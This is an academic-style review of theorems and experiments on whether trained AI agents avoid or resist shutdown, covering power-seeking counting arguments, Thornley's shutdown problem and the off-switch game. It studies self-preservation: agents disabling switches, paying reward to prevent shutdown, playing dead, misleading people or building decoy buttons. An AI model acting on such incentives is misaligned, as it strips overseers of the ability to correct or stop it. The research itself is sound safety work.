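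A small change to the fruit example shows how the objection affects the count. Suppose that surviving leads to the cherry or the apple with equal probability, and Pac-Man can't influence which. With values of 10, 9 and 0, he should die at once if the ghost is worth 10, since survival averages 4.5, or if it is worth 9, since survival averages 5. Four of the six assignments now favour immediate death, so the claim about every orbit is false here. With values of 10, 1 and 0, four of the six favour survival. Turner's sketch concerns an average over many reward functions, so it can't establish the claim about every orbit.

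The sketch is more convincing for that average. Suppose the reward of each end state is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, and Pac-Man can either die immediately or take one of two gambles, each with an even chance of two end states of its own. Immediate death is then best 37% of the time, compared with 33% if both surviving options had certain results. Randomness weakens the tendency to survive but doesn't reverse it in this case, because death beats any single gamble only half the time and so can't beat both more often than that.

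### Does keeping options open mean staying alive?

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2025) finds the same effect in a more general setting. Gallow, a philosopher, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But when she has more than two to choose from, and the strengths of her desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The values of a gamble's possible results partly average out, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst option. Shutting down can have a very predictable result, and this bias then favours it.

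Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues prove. In one example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes, she has a one in five chance of preferring the first to all the others, so she will probably wait.

But keeping choices open can be dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose there are up to ten rounds and she settles on a plan at the start. Playing leads to more choices, so ten of her eleven possible plans involve at least one shot. If every plan is equally likely, she will probably play. Gallow concludes that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards self-preservation.

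Turner and colleagues measure how open a state leaves the future with a quantity they call POWER. For a state $s$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, it is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state and rescales the rest to an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, OFF has a POWER of 1/2, which is the average of one draw. B2 has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. A1 comes to about 0.58 for a very patient agent, since the agent can visit A2 only every other step.

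An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment in the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal twice as often, because going through the state with more options is a detour for most reward functions.

### The Dreamland case

Thorstad objects that the same counting argument can support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems now imply that most reward functions favour entering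 it.

For the patrol robot that can wait at any corner, OFF was the best place to settle in one out of five reward assignments. If we replace OFF with a Dreamland of 20 states where the robot can stay, the best place is in Dreamland in 20 out of 24 assignments, or 83%.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for supporters of the counting argument. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland in place of an off switch. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. But then they have given up counting states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows that agents will avoid it.

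Accepting the prediction raises a problem that Thorstad does not discuss. The count favours Dreamland over useful work just as much as over resisting shutdown. An agent that left its route for Dreamland in 83% of cases would be harmless but also useless. Designers would need the agent to prefer Dreamland only when they wanted it to stop, and a count over all reward functions can't ensure that.

Denying the prediction is more plausible, but Turner and colleagues then need a reason to treat the dream states as one option and the corners as four. Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* addresses a related worry, that a modeller could reverse the result by relabelling one state as a million similar ones. Turner used to accept this but now holds that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the right model. That rules out relabelling, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, who changes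 the environment itself by adding states that the agent could visit.

Turner and Tadepalli's second condition gives a better answer, because it requires every reordering to produce an allowed setting. If only reward functions that give all dream states the same value are allowed, then a corner's reward can't be moved to just one dream state. Dreamland then counts as one option, so its share falls from 83% back to 20%.

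By the same test, the four corners also count as one option if the robot's goal distinguishes only between patrolling and not patrolling, and shutdown is then best half the time. The counting argument therefore needs to assume that goals distinguish more finely between the results of staying active than between the results of shutting down. This may often be true, since a running machine can bring about many more results than one that is off. But it depends on which goals an agent is likely to have, and Thorstad is right that the number of states alone can't establish it.

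## Would a trained agent avoid shutdown in a situation it never met in training?

A count over all possible reward functions includes many that training rules out. Krakovna and Kramar count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They prove that most of these goals still favour avoiding shutdown when the agent faces a new situation. Their result predicts what a trained agent will do only if training is about equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit. Both Thorstad and Turner reject that assumption.

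### Several goals can fit the same training

A trained agent has a preferred action in every state it visited during training. Krakovna and Kramar call a reward function training-compatible if, in each of those states, the preferred action has the highest expected return. The training-compatible goal set contains all such reward functions. It includes the designers' own reward function, because the definition assumes the agent learned to behave optimally in training. It usually includes many others as well.

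Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end therefore required the same moves, so both goals were training-compatible. In tests with the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

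The agent may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. A character running to the end will pick up some coins by accident, so the researchers measured how often it would have touched an invisible one. The agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicted. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

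*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally, using the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Two goals can lead to the same predictions on all the training code but different predictions on adversarial code. The paper proves that training in such an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof does not establish how likely this failure is.

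### From the training record to a new state

Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in a state it has never visited. One action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, which is also new to the agent. The other actions lead to other new states, from which the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. As before, the shutdown state gives its reward only once and no reward is negative.

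Suppose the patrol robot trained in a building where it could patrol a square route or idle at its dock, and it learned to patrol. Its owner then moves it to a second building, which has its own dock, square route and OFF state. From the training record, we can infer only that the rewards in the first building make patrolling at least as good as idling, so the rewards in the second building could be anything.

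For any training-compatible goal that favours shutdown in the second building, we can make a new goal by swapping the rewards of OFF and one of the new corners. The swap changes nothing in the first building, so the new goal is also training-compatible. If that corner's discounted visit count V is above 1, the new goal favours patrolling, by the earlier argument about repeated visits.

Let n be the number of reachable recurrent states with V above 1. Each goal that favours shutdown then has n partners that favour continuing, one for each swap. No two goals share a partner, because we can tell from the partner which swap took place and undo it. The corner that received OFF's old reward now has a higher reward than OFF or any other corner in the count.

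This is Theorem 2. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the agent's choice is retargetable away from shutdown with a factor of n, using only goals that fit the training record. Goals that favour continuing therefore outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. Among goals with a strict preference, at least n/(n + 1) avoid shutdown, which is 50% for n = 1, 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 99. For the robot in the second building, the minimum depends on the discount factor:

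| γ | New corners with V above 1 | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 80% |

The true share can be higher. Suppose the five rewards for OFF and the corners are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, and γ = 0.9. Patrolling is better in all 120 orders, because the route is worth at least 23 and OFF at most 5. If one of these five states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the share is exactly 80%.

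Each extra corner with V above 1 raises the minimum, unlike in Turner and colleagues' count. At γ = 0.99, a route of 104 corners has 44 with V above 1, which raises the minimum from 80% to 98%. The robot reaches the other 60 too late or too rarely for V to exceed 1.

### What happens without each assumption

The theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal, which Krakovna and Kramar treat as a reward function. The agent only has to behave as if it were maximising some reward function, both in training and in the new situation. As one participant in an online discussion of the paper pointed out, it need not contain anything like a stored list of rewards. An agent that becomes confused in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. One example is a CoinRun agent whose character dies or gets stuck, which researchers class as a failure of capability.

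If rewards can be negative, most reward assignments can favour shutdown instead. Suppose one of the five states has a reward of −1 and the others have 0. The robot should patrol if OFF has the −1 and shut down if one of the four corners has it, so four of the five assignments favour shutdown.

The discount factor must be high enough that at least one reachable recurrent state has V above 1. If the new route lay at the end of a ten-step corridor, no corner would meet this condition at γ = 0.7, so n would be 0 and the theorem would give no guarantee.

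The theorem also assumes that the robot can't return to the first building. If it could, the corners there would be reachable recurrent states, but swapping their rewards might make patrolling the wrong choice in training. The swapped rewards would then fall outside the training-compatible set, so those corners could not count towards n. Krakovna has suggested that future work could weaken this assumption.

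A route from the training states to the new ones causes a problem that the paper's list of assumptions doesn't cover. Suppose the robot passed an open door to the second building on every training lap and never went through it. With γ = 0.99, let each old corner be worth 1, the new OFF 30 and the new corners 0. Staying on the old route is worth 100, so this goal fits the training record. If a swap gives the 30 to the third new corner instead, the route behind the door is worth more than 700. A robot with the new goal would have gone through the door, so that goal doesn't fit the record. The proof therefore works only if no action available in training could have led to the new states, or if training-compatibility ignores such actions.

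Finally, the argument requires that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training. Suppose the robot had learned to shut down in the first building, and both buildings led to the same OFF state. OFF would then have to be worth at least as much as the old route under every goal compatible with training. Swapping OFF's reward with that of a worthless new corner would make shutdown the wrong choice in the first building, so the resulting goal would no longer be compatible with training.

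This protection disappears if the state includes the robot's location, because "off in the second building" is then a new state. The theorem therefore applies no matter how often the robot has shut down in the first building.

### Is every compatible goal equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which lets them convert a share of goals into a probability. "Uniformly" has no single meaning when there are infinitely many possible rewards, and Thorstad suggests limiting the rewards to a finite set of values.

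The argument can do with less than a uniform draw. It is enough that no goal that favours shutdown is more likely than any of its n partners. If each is k times as likely as each of its partners, the minimum probability of avoiding shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

For n = 10, this is 50% if k is 10 and 9% if k is 100. A moderate bias towards shutdown therefore weakens the conclusion, which no longer holds if the bias is strong.

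Thorstad objects, in effect, that good training can make this bias very strong. He imagines finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. Most people would walk away, although they have never been in that situation, because they have learned in other situations not to steal. They could also kill the snake or use it to scare children, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that they walk away. If an artificial agent's goal were drawn uniformly, a goal that favours walking away would be no more likely than its counterpart that favours theft. The agent's chance of walking away would then be at most one half, and would fall with each extra option.

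According to Thorstad, this conflicts with what researchers know about today's leading agents, which learn to represent features such as snakes and theft and respond to them in new combinations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may honour one in a new situation, especially if it is urgent and comes with good reasons.

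In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues more generally that reassigning an agent's values shows how it could easily have turned out only if the process that formed its values could easily have produced the new ones. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the possible reassignments, down from half, but the person is no more likely to turn out a criminal.

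This is a serious problem for the uniform draw, because the theorem doesn't account for similarity between states. Krakovna and Kramar count a CoinRun level as entirely new if the coin has moved, even when everything else on the screen could have appeared in training. But generalising from similar situations doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The CoinRun agent generalised from familiar levels, but it mostly carried over the habit of running to the end. An agent can carry over a habit of shutting down on request only if training gave it one. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem doesn't address this.

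### The maze agent

In an online exchange with Krakovna, Turner tested the uniform draw against a real network that controlled a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, and the mouse received a reward only when it reached the cheese. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Turner had predicted this before seeing the results, on the theory that networks learn to pursue things that accompanied reward in training.

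This result would have been unlikely if the agent's goal had been drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with training. Such a goal can reward anything outside training, such as standing on the bottom-left square. If a goal rewarded one random square of a 13-by-13 maze, that square would be in the top-right area only about 15% of the time.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies channels, or groups of units, inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers could steer the mouse by replacing the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This was harder when the target was far from the path to the top-right corner. When the replacement activity came from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The corner therefore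 attracted the mouse independently of the cheese.

Another participant objected that some reward function might still explain all this behaviour. Turner agreed that one could nearly always find such a function afterwards, but replied that the uniform draw had failed as a prediction. Turner also doubted that the network represented and maximised a reward function.

Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't predict how a network will generalise, but she claimed that shutdown avoidance might be predictable even when the exact goal isn't. She considered an attraction to cheese or to the corner a training-compatible goal in a broad sense, and thought a system that pursued such goals would probably still avoid shutdown.

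This could be true of the patrol robot without a uniform draw. Suppose it learned to value corners and anything that resembles them. The OFF state in the second building resembles nothing that gave reward in training, so the robot gives it a value of zero. Patrolling is then better at any discount factor and with any number of corners. This prediction is stronger than the theorem's 80%, but it comes from what the robot learned to value rather than from counting. If the robot had instead been rewarded for stopping on request, the same reasoning would favour shutdown.

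Krakovna added that the result assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for language models. Turner at first saw nothing in the assumptions that excluded language models, but then accepted one relevant difference, which is that their fine-tuning commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model and the theorem does not.

By the end, the two agreed that shutdown avoidance follows from the assumptions, but still disagreed about whether the assumptions are realistic enough to matter. Turner still expected goal-directed systems to tend to seek power, but thought this theorem was not a valid argument for it. Turner also regretted the thousands of hours spent on the earlier power-seeking theorems, and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers.

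### Starting from an agent that shuts down

Krakovna later studied agents that do shut down. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask how much such an agent's situation can change before it stops shutting down. Answering this requires a measure of how similar two situations are, which Theorem 2 lacks.

Their first result concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. It measures the distance between two states by comparing what happens after each possible action $a$:

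$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big\{c_R\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+c_T\,W_d\big(P(s_1,a),P(s_2,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. $W_d$ is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. Two states are therefore close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close match in the other.

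Suppose that every policy within ε of the optimal return shuts down within N steps on average, wherever it starts. Theorem 5.7 shows that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The environment and the policy can therefore both change a little without preventing shutdown. The theorem also requires that no other state be too similar to the shutdown state.

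Gunter and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary with an example they call "playing dead", in which the robot's off switch is replaced with a sleep mode. The robot wakes with probability 0.001 at each step, so it sleeps for about 1,000 steps on average and then goes back to work. By the distance measure, the sleep mode is almost the same as OFF, yet no near-optimal policy ever reaches OFF, because every route that used to lead there now leads to the sleep mode. The agent couldn't shut down even if it tried, so the example is closer to a faulty switch than to an agent that hides its intentions, although Gunter and colleagues say it can be described as deceptive.

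The second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and requires no reward function. Each state corresponds to an embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents its input. The policy must be smooth, meaning that a small change in these numbers changes the probabilities of its actions only slightly. Theorem 6.5 then limits how quickly the probability of eventual shutdown can fall. For a small enough change of size $x$, the fall is less than

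$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)m\,x$$

where $m$ is the number of shutdown states and λ is roughly the chance that an agent still on its way to shutdown keeps running for another step. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, a change of 0.0001 lowers the probability by at most 1.1 percentage points. With λ = 0.99, the limit for the same change is 101 points, which guarantees nothing.

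For language models, the limit is likely to be even less useful, because $x$ includes the total movement of all the embeddings multiplied by the number of states. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. A more capable model may represent tests and real use more differently, which makes the change larger. Both results concern whether the agent eventually shuts down, so an agent that resisted shutdown for a while first would still count as safe.

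The stability results are consistent with Theorem 2 because they cover very small changes, while Theorem 2 covers a complete break between training and the new situation. Most real deployments probably fall between these extremes, where neither gives a useful guarantee. The first stability result also assumes that we know which reward function the agent pursues, so it doesn't resolve the problem that CoinRun illustrates.

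### Evidence on how goals generalise

Experiments on generalisation are evidence against the uniform draw. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The trained agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. If training put no limits on goals in unvisited states, this small increase in the variety of coin positions should not have affected the agent's behaviour throughout the level.

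In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the question on a larger scale. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them further with a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first.

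The training did nothing to make an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the Elo method that ranks chess players, and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This supports a weak version of the assumption that agents learn a goal. It also conflicts with a uniform draw, which would make the rewards in each new maze independent of those in the others, so the scores would be right only about half the time.

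The preferences also depended on training history. Agents tended to favour objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two stages often stayed attracted to a feature of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked it. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model was more accurate than a baseline that gave equal probability to reaching either object or neither. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two.

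These results favour Thorstad's and Turner's view that goals generalise by similarity, but they also show that goals can generalise through similarities the designer didn't intend. Training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another. The evidence is limited to one kind of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

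Which goal an agent learns can depend on the training method as well as the compatible set. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of choosing training levels. Domain randomisation generates levels at random and trains for the highest average reward. Regret-based training concentrates on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. Levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute may be so rare that failing them hardly affects the average, but an agent that fails them has high regret on them. In grid worlds, agents trained by domain randomisation learned substitute goals, while regret-based training was more robust, though not perfect.

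None of these experiments gave the agent a choice to shut down. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested language models by inserting a shutdown request partway through a task. Across seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on software repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of the repair tests but 11.7% of the command-line tests.

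A strong default towards avoiding shutdown would have produced far higher rates. The results suggest that these language models usually carry a habit of compliance into new tasks, as Thorstad would expect, though less reliably in some settings than in others. They don't directly test the theorem, because Krakovna excluded language models.

For a more direct test, researchers could add a shutdown square to mazes like Brown and Young's, train some agents to enter it on a signal, and then test them with new signals, some more like the original than others, in mazes with different numbers of rewarding loops. If the uniform draw is right, agents should avoid the square more often as the number of loops grows, whatever their earlier training with the signal. If agents generalise by similarity, avoidance should depend mainly on how closely the new signal resembles the old one. The experiment could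 also measure how quickly shutdown becomes less reliable as the setting changes, and Gunter and colleagues could compare that rate with their theoretical limits.

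## Is declining to shut down the same as resisting shutdown?

In the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Krakovna and Kramar, the agent chooses whether to shut itself down. The practical worry is that a system will interfere when people try to switch it off. A patrol robot that picks "go" over "stop" has declined to shut down, but its owner can still turn it off.

Turner and colleagues move quickly from declining to shut down to resisting shutdown. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This follows in one special case, where the owner is certain to press the switch unless the robot disables it, and the robot loses nothing by disabling it. Leaving the switch alone then leads to OFF just as surely as choosing "stop" does. The inference is weaker if the owner might not press the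 switch, if the robot loses something by disabling it, or if the owner's decision gives the robot new information.

### Preventing, causing or leaving alone

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) models an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. Its action affects only the probability of a press, not what happens if the button is or isn't pressed.

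The model describes an agent after training, so it has preferences but no reward function. Thornley's First Theorem requires six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- The agent predicts what would follow each action, including its own next choice, and judges the action by that.
- The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
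- If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- The agent's preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. This follows because all three actions lead to the same two prospects with different probabilities, so the agent picks the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely. Even a slight preference is enough, since the agent gives up nothing by acting in this model.

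The patrol robot, which maximises its expected return from the states it visits, meets all six conditions. The theorem therefore implies that if the robot would decline to shut down, by choosing "go" over "stop", it would also resist, by making shutdown by someone else less likely, provided that it can do so without otherwise lowering its expected return. Thornley's example of a system that can't resist is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that doesn't know people could shut it down and has no means of stopping them.

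### What preventing shutdown is worth

When interference has a price, the strength of the preference matters, and repeated reward can make it very strong. Let W be the value of continuing and $r_{\text{off}}$ the value of shutting down. Lowering the probability of shutdown from g to f is then worth

$$(g-f)(W-r_{\text{off}})$$

Thornley's paper contains no such calculation for a robot, but its model is easy to apply. Suppose the robot gets 1 per step for as long as it runs, OFF gives 1 on entry only, and the robot can cut the chance of shutdown from 0.9 to 0.1:

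| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 10 | 100 |
| Value of shutting down | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value with a 0.9 chance of shutdown | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Expected value with a 0.1 chance of shutdown | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| Most the robot would pay for the change | 7.2 | 79.2 |

The robot should work on the switch if this means giving up less reward than the figure in the last row. For example, if the robot earned no reward while it worked, and the owner did not reach the switch until the robot had finished, the work would be worthwhile for up to 14 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 210 steps at γ = 0.99.

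If OFF gives 1 at every step, the robot should sacrifice no reward to prevent shutdown, because continuing is worth no more. If every reward is −1, OFF gives its reward only once, and γ = 0.99, the robot should sacrifice up to 79.2 in reward to raise the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) includes a simulation with a similar incentive. An agent called the child can disable a supervisor called the mother, who otherwise interrupts its reward. Disabling her takes one step and then yields γr/(1 − γ), where r is the child's own reward per step. With r set to 6, the child frequently disabled the mother in all five runs of each "STOP" condition. In the "correction" conditions, its probability of doing so rounded to zero. The paper concludes that the reward for care would have to grow with the child's own reward to prevent this.

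### Indifference and patience

An agent with no preference about the shutdown button has no reason to touch it. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one prospect makes the agent prefer that one.

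Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers those that yield more. If a short run and a long run can each yield from 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 possible pairs. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, and it prefers either the longer or the shorter run in at least 30. Similarly, the patrol robot at γ = 0.99 is indifferent to shutdown only if OFF gives exactly 100. It has a reason to protect its switch from the owner if OFF gives 99, and a reason to get the owner to press it if OFF gives 101. Thornley has therefore explored training agents whose preferences are incomplete.

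The Third Theorem concerns agents that must give something up to affect the button. It assumes that only two features of a run matter to the agent, namely how well it achieves its goal at each step and when shutdown comes. Suppose the agent is patient enough to make some trades between an earlier and a later step. It prefers $\langle i-e,\ j+ke\rangle$ to $\langle i,\ j\rangle$, and prefers $\langle i,\ j\rangle$ to $\langle i+e,\ j-le\rangle$, where the numbers measure goal achievement at the two steps and e is the amount at stake in the earlier one. Then at least one of the following is true:

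- The agent prefers $\langle i-e,\ j+ke\rangle$ to $\langle i,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$, so it would give up e to prevent a later shutdown.
- The agent prefers $\langle i,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle i+e,\ j-le\rangle$, so it would give up e to bring a later shutdown about.

This follows from comparing $\langle i,\ j\rangle$ with $\langle i,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$. If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutting down, the first trade makes continuing better still. If it prefers shutdown, the second trade makes continuing even worse.

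In Thornley's example, an agent prefers finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today, and it considers finding no facts before shutdown no better than shutting down at once. It would therefore give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding 101 tomorrow. An agent that discounts by γ has this preference whenever γ is above about 0.495, so the preference requires very little patience. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to affect the button. The theorem does not show that the agent can manipulate the button effectively for a sacrifice it would accept. Thornley considers making agents impatient, and says the question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

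Designers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the third condition of the First Theorem. Thornley gives two reasons why this offers no assurance. First, the aversion may be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block a button might still mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Second, the aversion may be too weak. An aversion worth 100 would stop the patrol robot from making the change in the table, but if the robot's reward doubled to 2 per step and OFF still gave 1, the change would be worth 159.2 at γ = 0.99.

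### When someone asks first

Thorstad objects that Thornley's agents decide about the shutdown button before anyone has asked them to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent can prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may request shutdown, and argues that the request can change what the agent believes and which history it prefers.

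A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs by giving it evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose continuing is normally worth 100 to the patrol robot, but there is one chance in a thousand that it leads to a disaster worth −10,000. On average, continuing is worth about 90, while shutting down is worth 1. Suppose also that the owner asks the robot to stop in 90% of the cases where a disaster is coming and in 1% of the others. After a request, the probability of disaster is about 8% and continuing is worth about −735. The robot should then stop, which is consistent with Thornley's theorem because the robot prefers the button to be pressed.

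But this works only if the disaster lowers the robot's own reward and the request is evidence of the disaster. If the owner switches the robot off every evening, a request is equally likely on safe and dangerous days, so continuing is still worth about 90. Thorstad is concerned with requests made to avert an existential catastrophe, which would be strong evidence of danger. Thornley wants agents to shut down whenever someone presses the button, including for routine maintenance or replacement by a newer system.

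A request can also matter to an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent may not generally mind having manipulated the button, but may mind having done so after a request. This violates Thornley's third condition, so the First Theorem no longer applies. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a related idea in a formal game, where a robot that serves a person's preferences receives the shutdown instruction together with those preferences.

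However, an agent that prefers obeying requests to disobeying them can still have a reason to prevent them. The dog would rather obey an order to drop its food than disobey it, but it would most like to eat without getting the order, so it has a reason to stay out of earshot. If the patrol robot values running without a request at 100 and obeying a request at 1, cutting the chance of a request from 0.9 to 0.1 is again worth 79.2 to it. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires agents not to prevent requests, and a preference for obeying them doesn't ensure this. An agent that treats requests as useful evidence has less reason to avoid them, because hearing one helps it choose better.

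### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) centres on this use of evidence. In its model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how good a proposed action would be for her. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth an unknown amount U to both of them, and switching off is worth 0.

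If the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human then blocks only harmful actions. The robot benefits from the off switch, so it has no reason to disable it.

The benefit of waiting disappears if the robot treats the human's decision as a random event. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth pU on average, which is never more than the robot would get by choosing the better of acting and switching off. This applies to the patrol robot in the table, because it learns nothing from the owner's press. A robot that is certain of U also learns nothing, and should wait only if the human makes no mistakes.

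Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how much depends on those mistakes. An assistant called Rob is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere in some range. Neth discusses the first two ranges below, and the third extends the calculation to a more confident Rob:

| Range of possible values | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if Alice never errs | Asking is better if Alice errs in fewer than |
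|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of cases |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of cases |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% of cases |

An error here means Alice approves a booking she won't like or rejects one she would. She might misjudge her own wishes or lie about them, or Rob might mishear her. As Rob becomes more confident, it has less to gain from asking, so even a tiny error rate is enough to make it book without asking.

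Multiplying every value in the table by 100, as a long run of repeated benefits or harms might do, leaves the error rates unchanged. Repeated reward therefore doesn't by itself lead an uncertain agent to disable its off switch. It increases both the possible benefits and the possible harms, and the agent's choice still depends on its confidence and the human's reliability. However, a fixed penalty for disabling the switch would matter less when the other values are larger.

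For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

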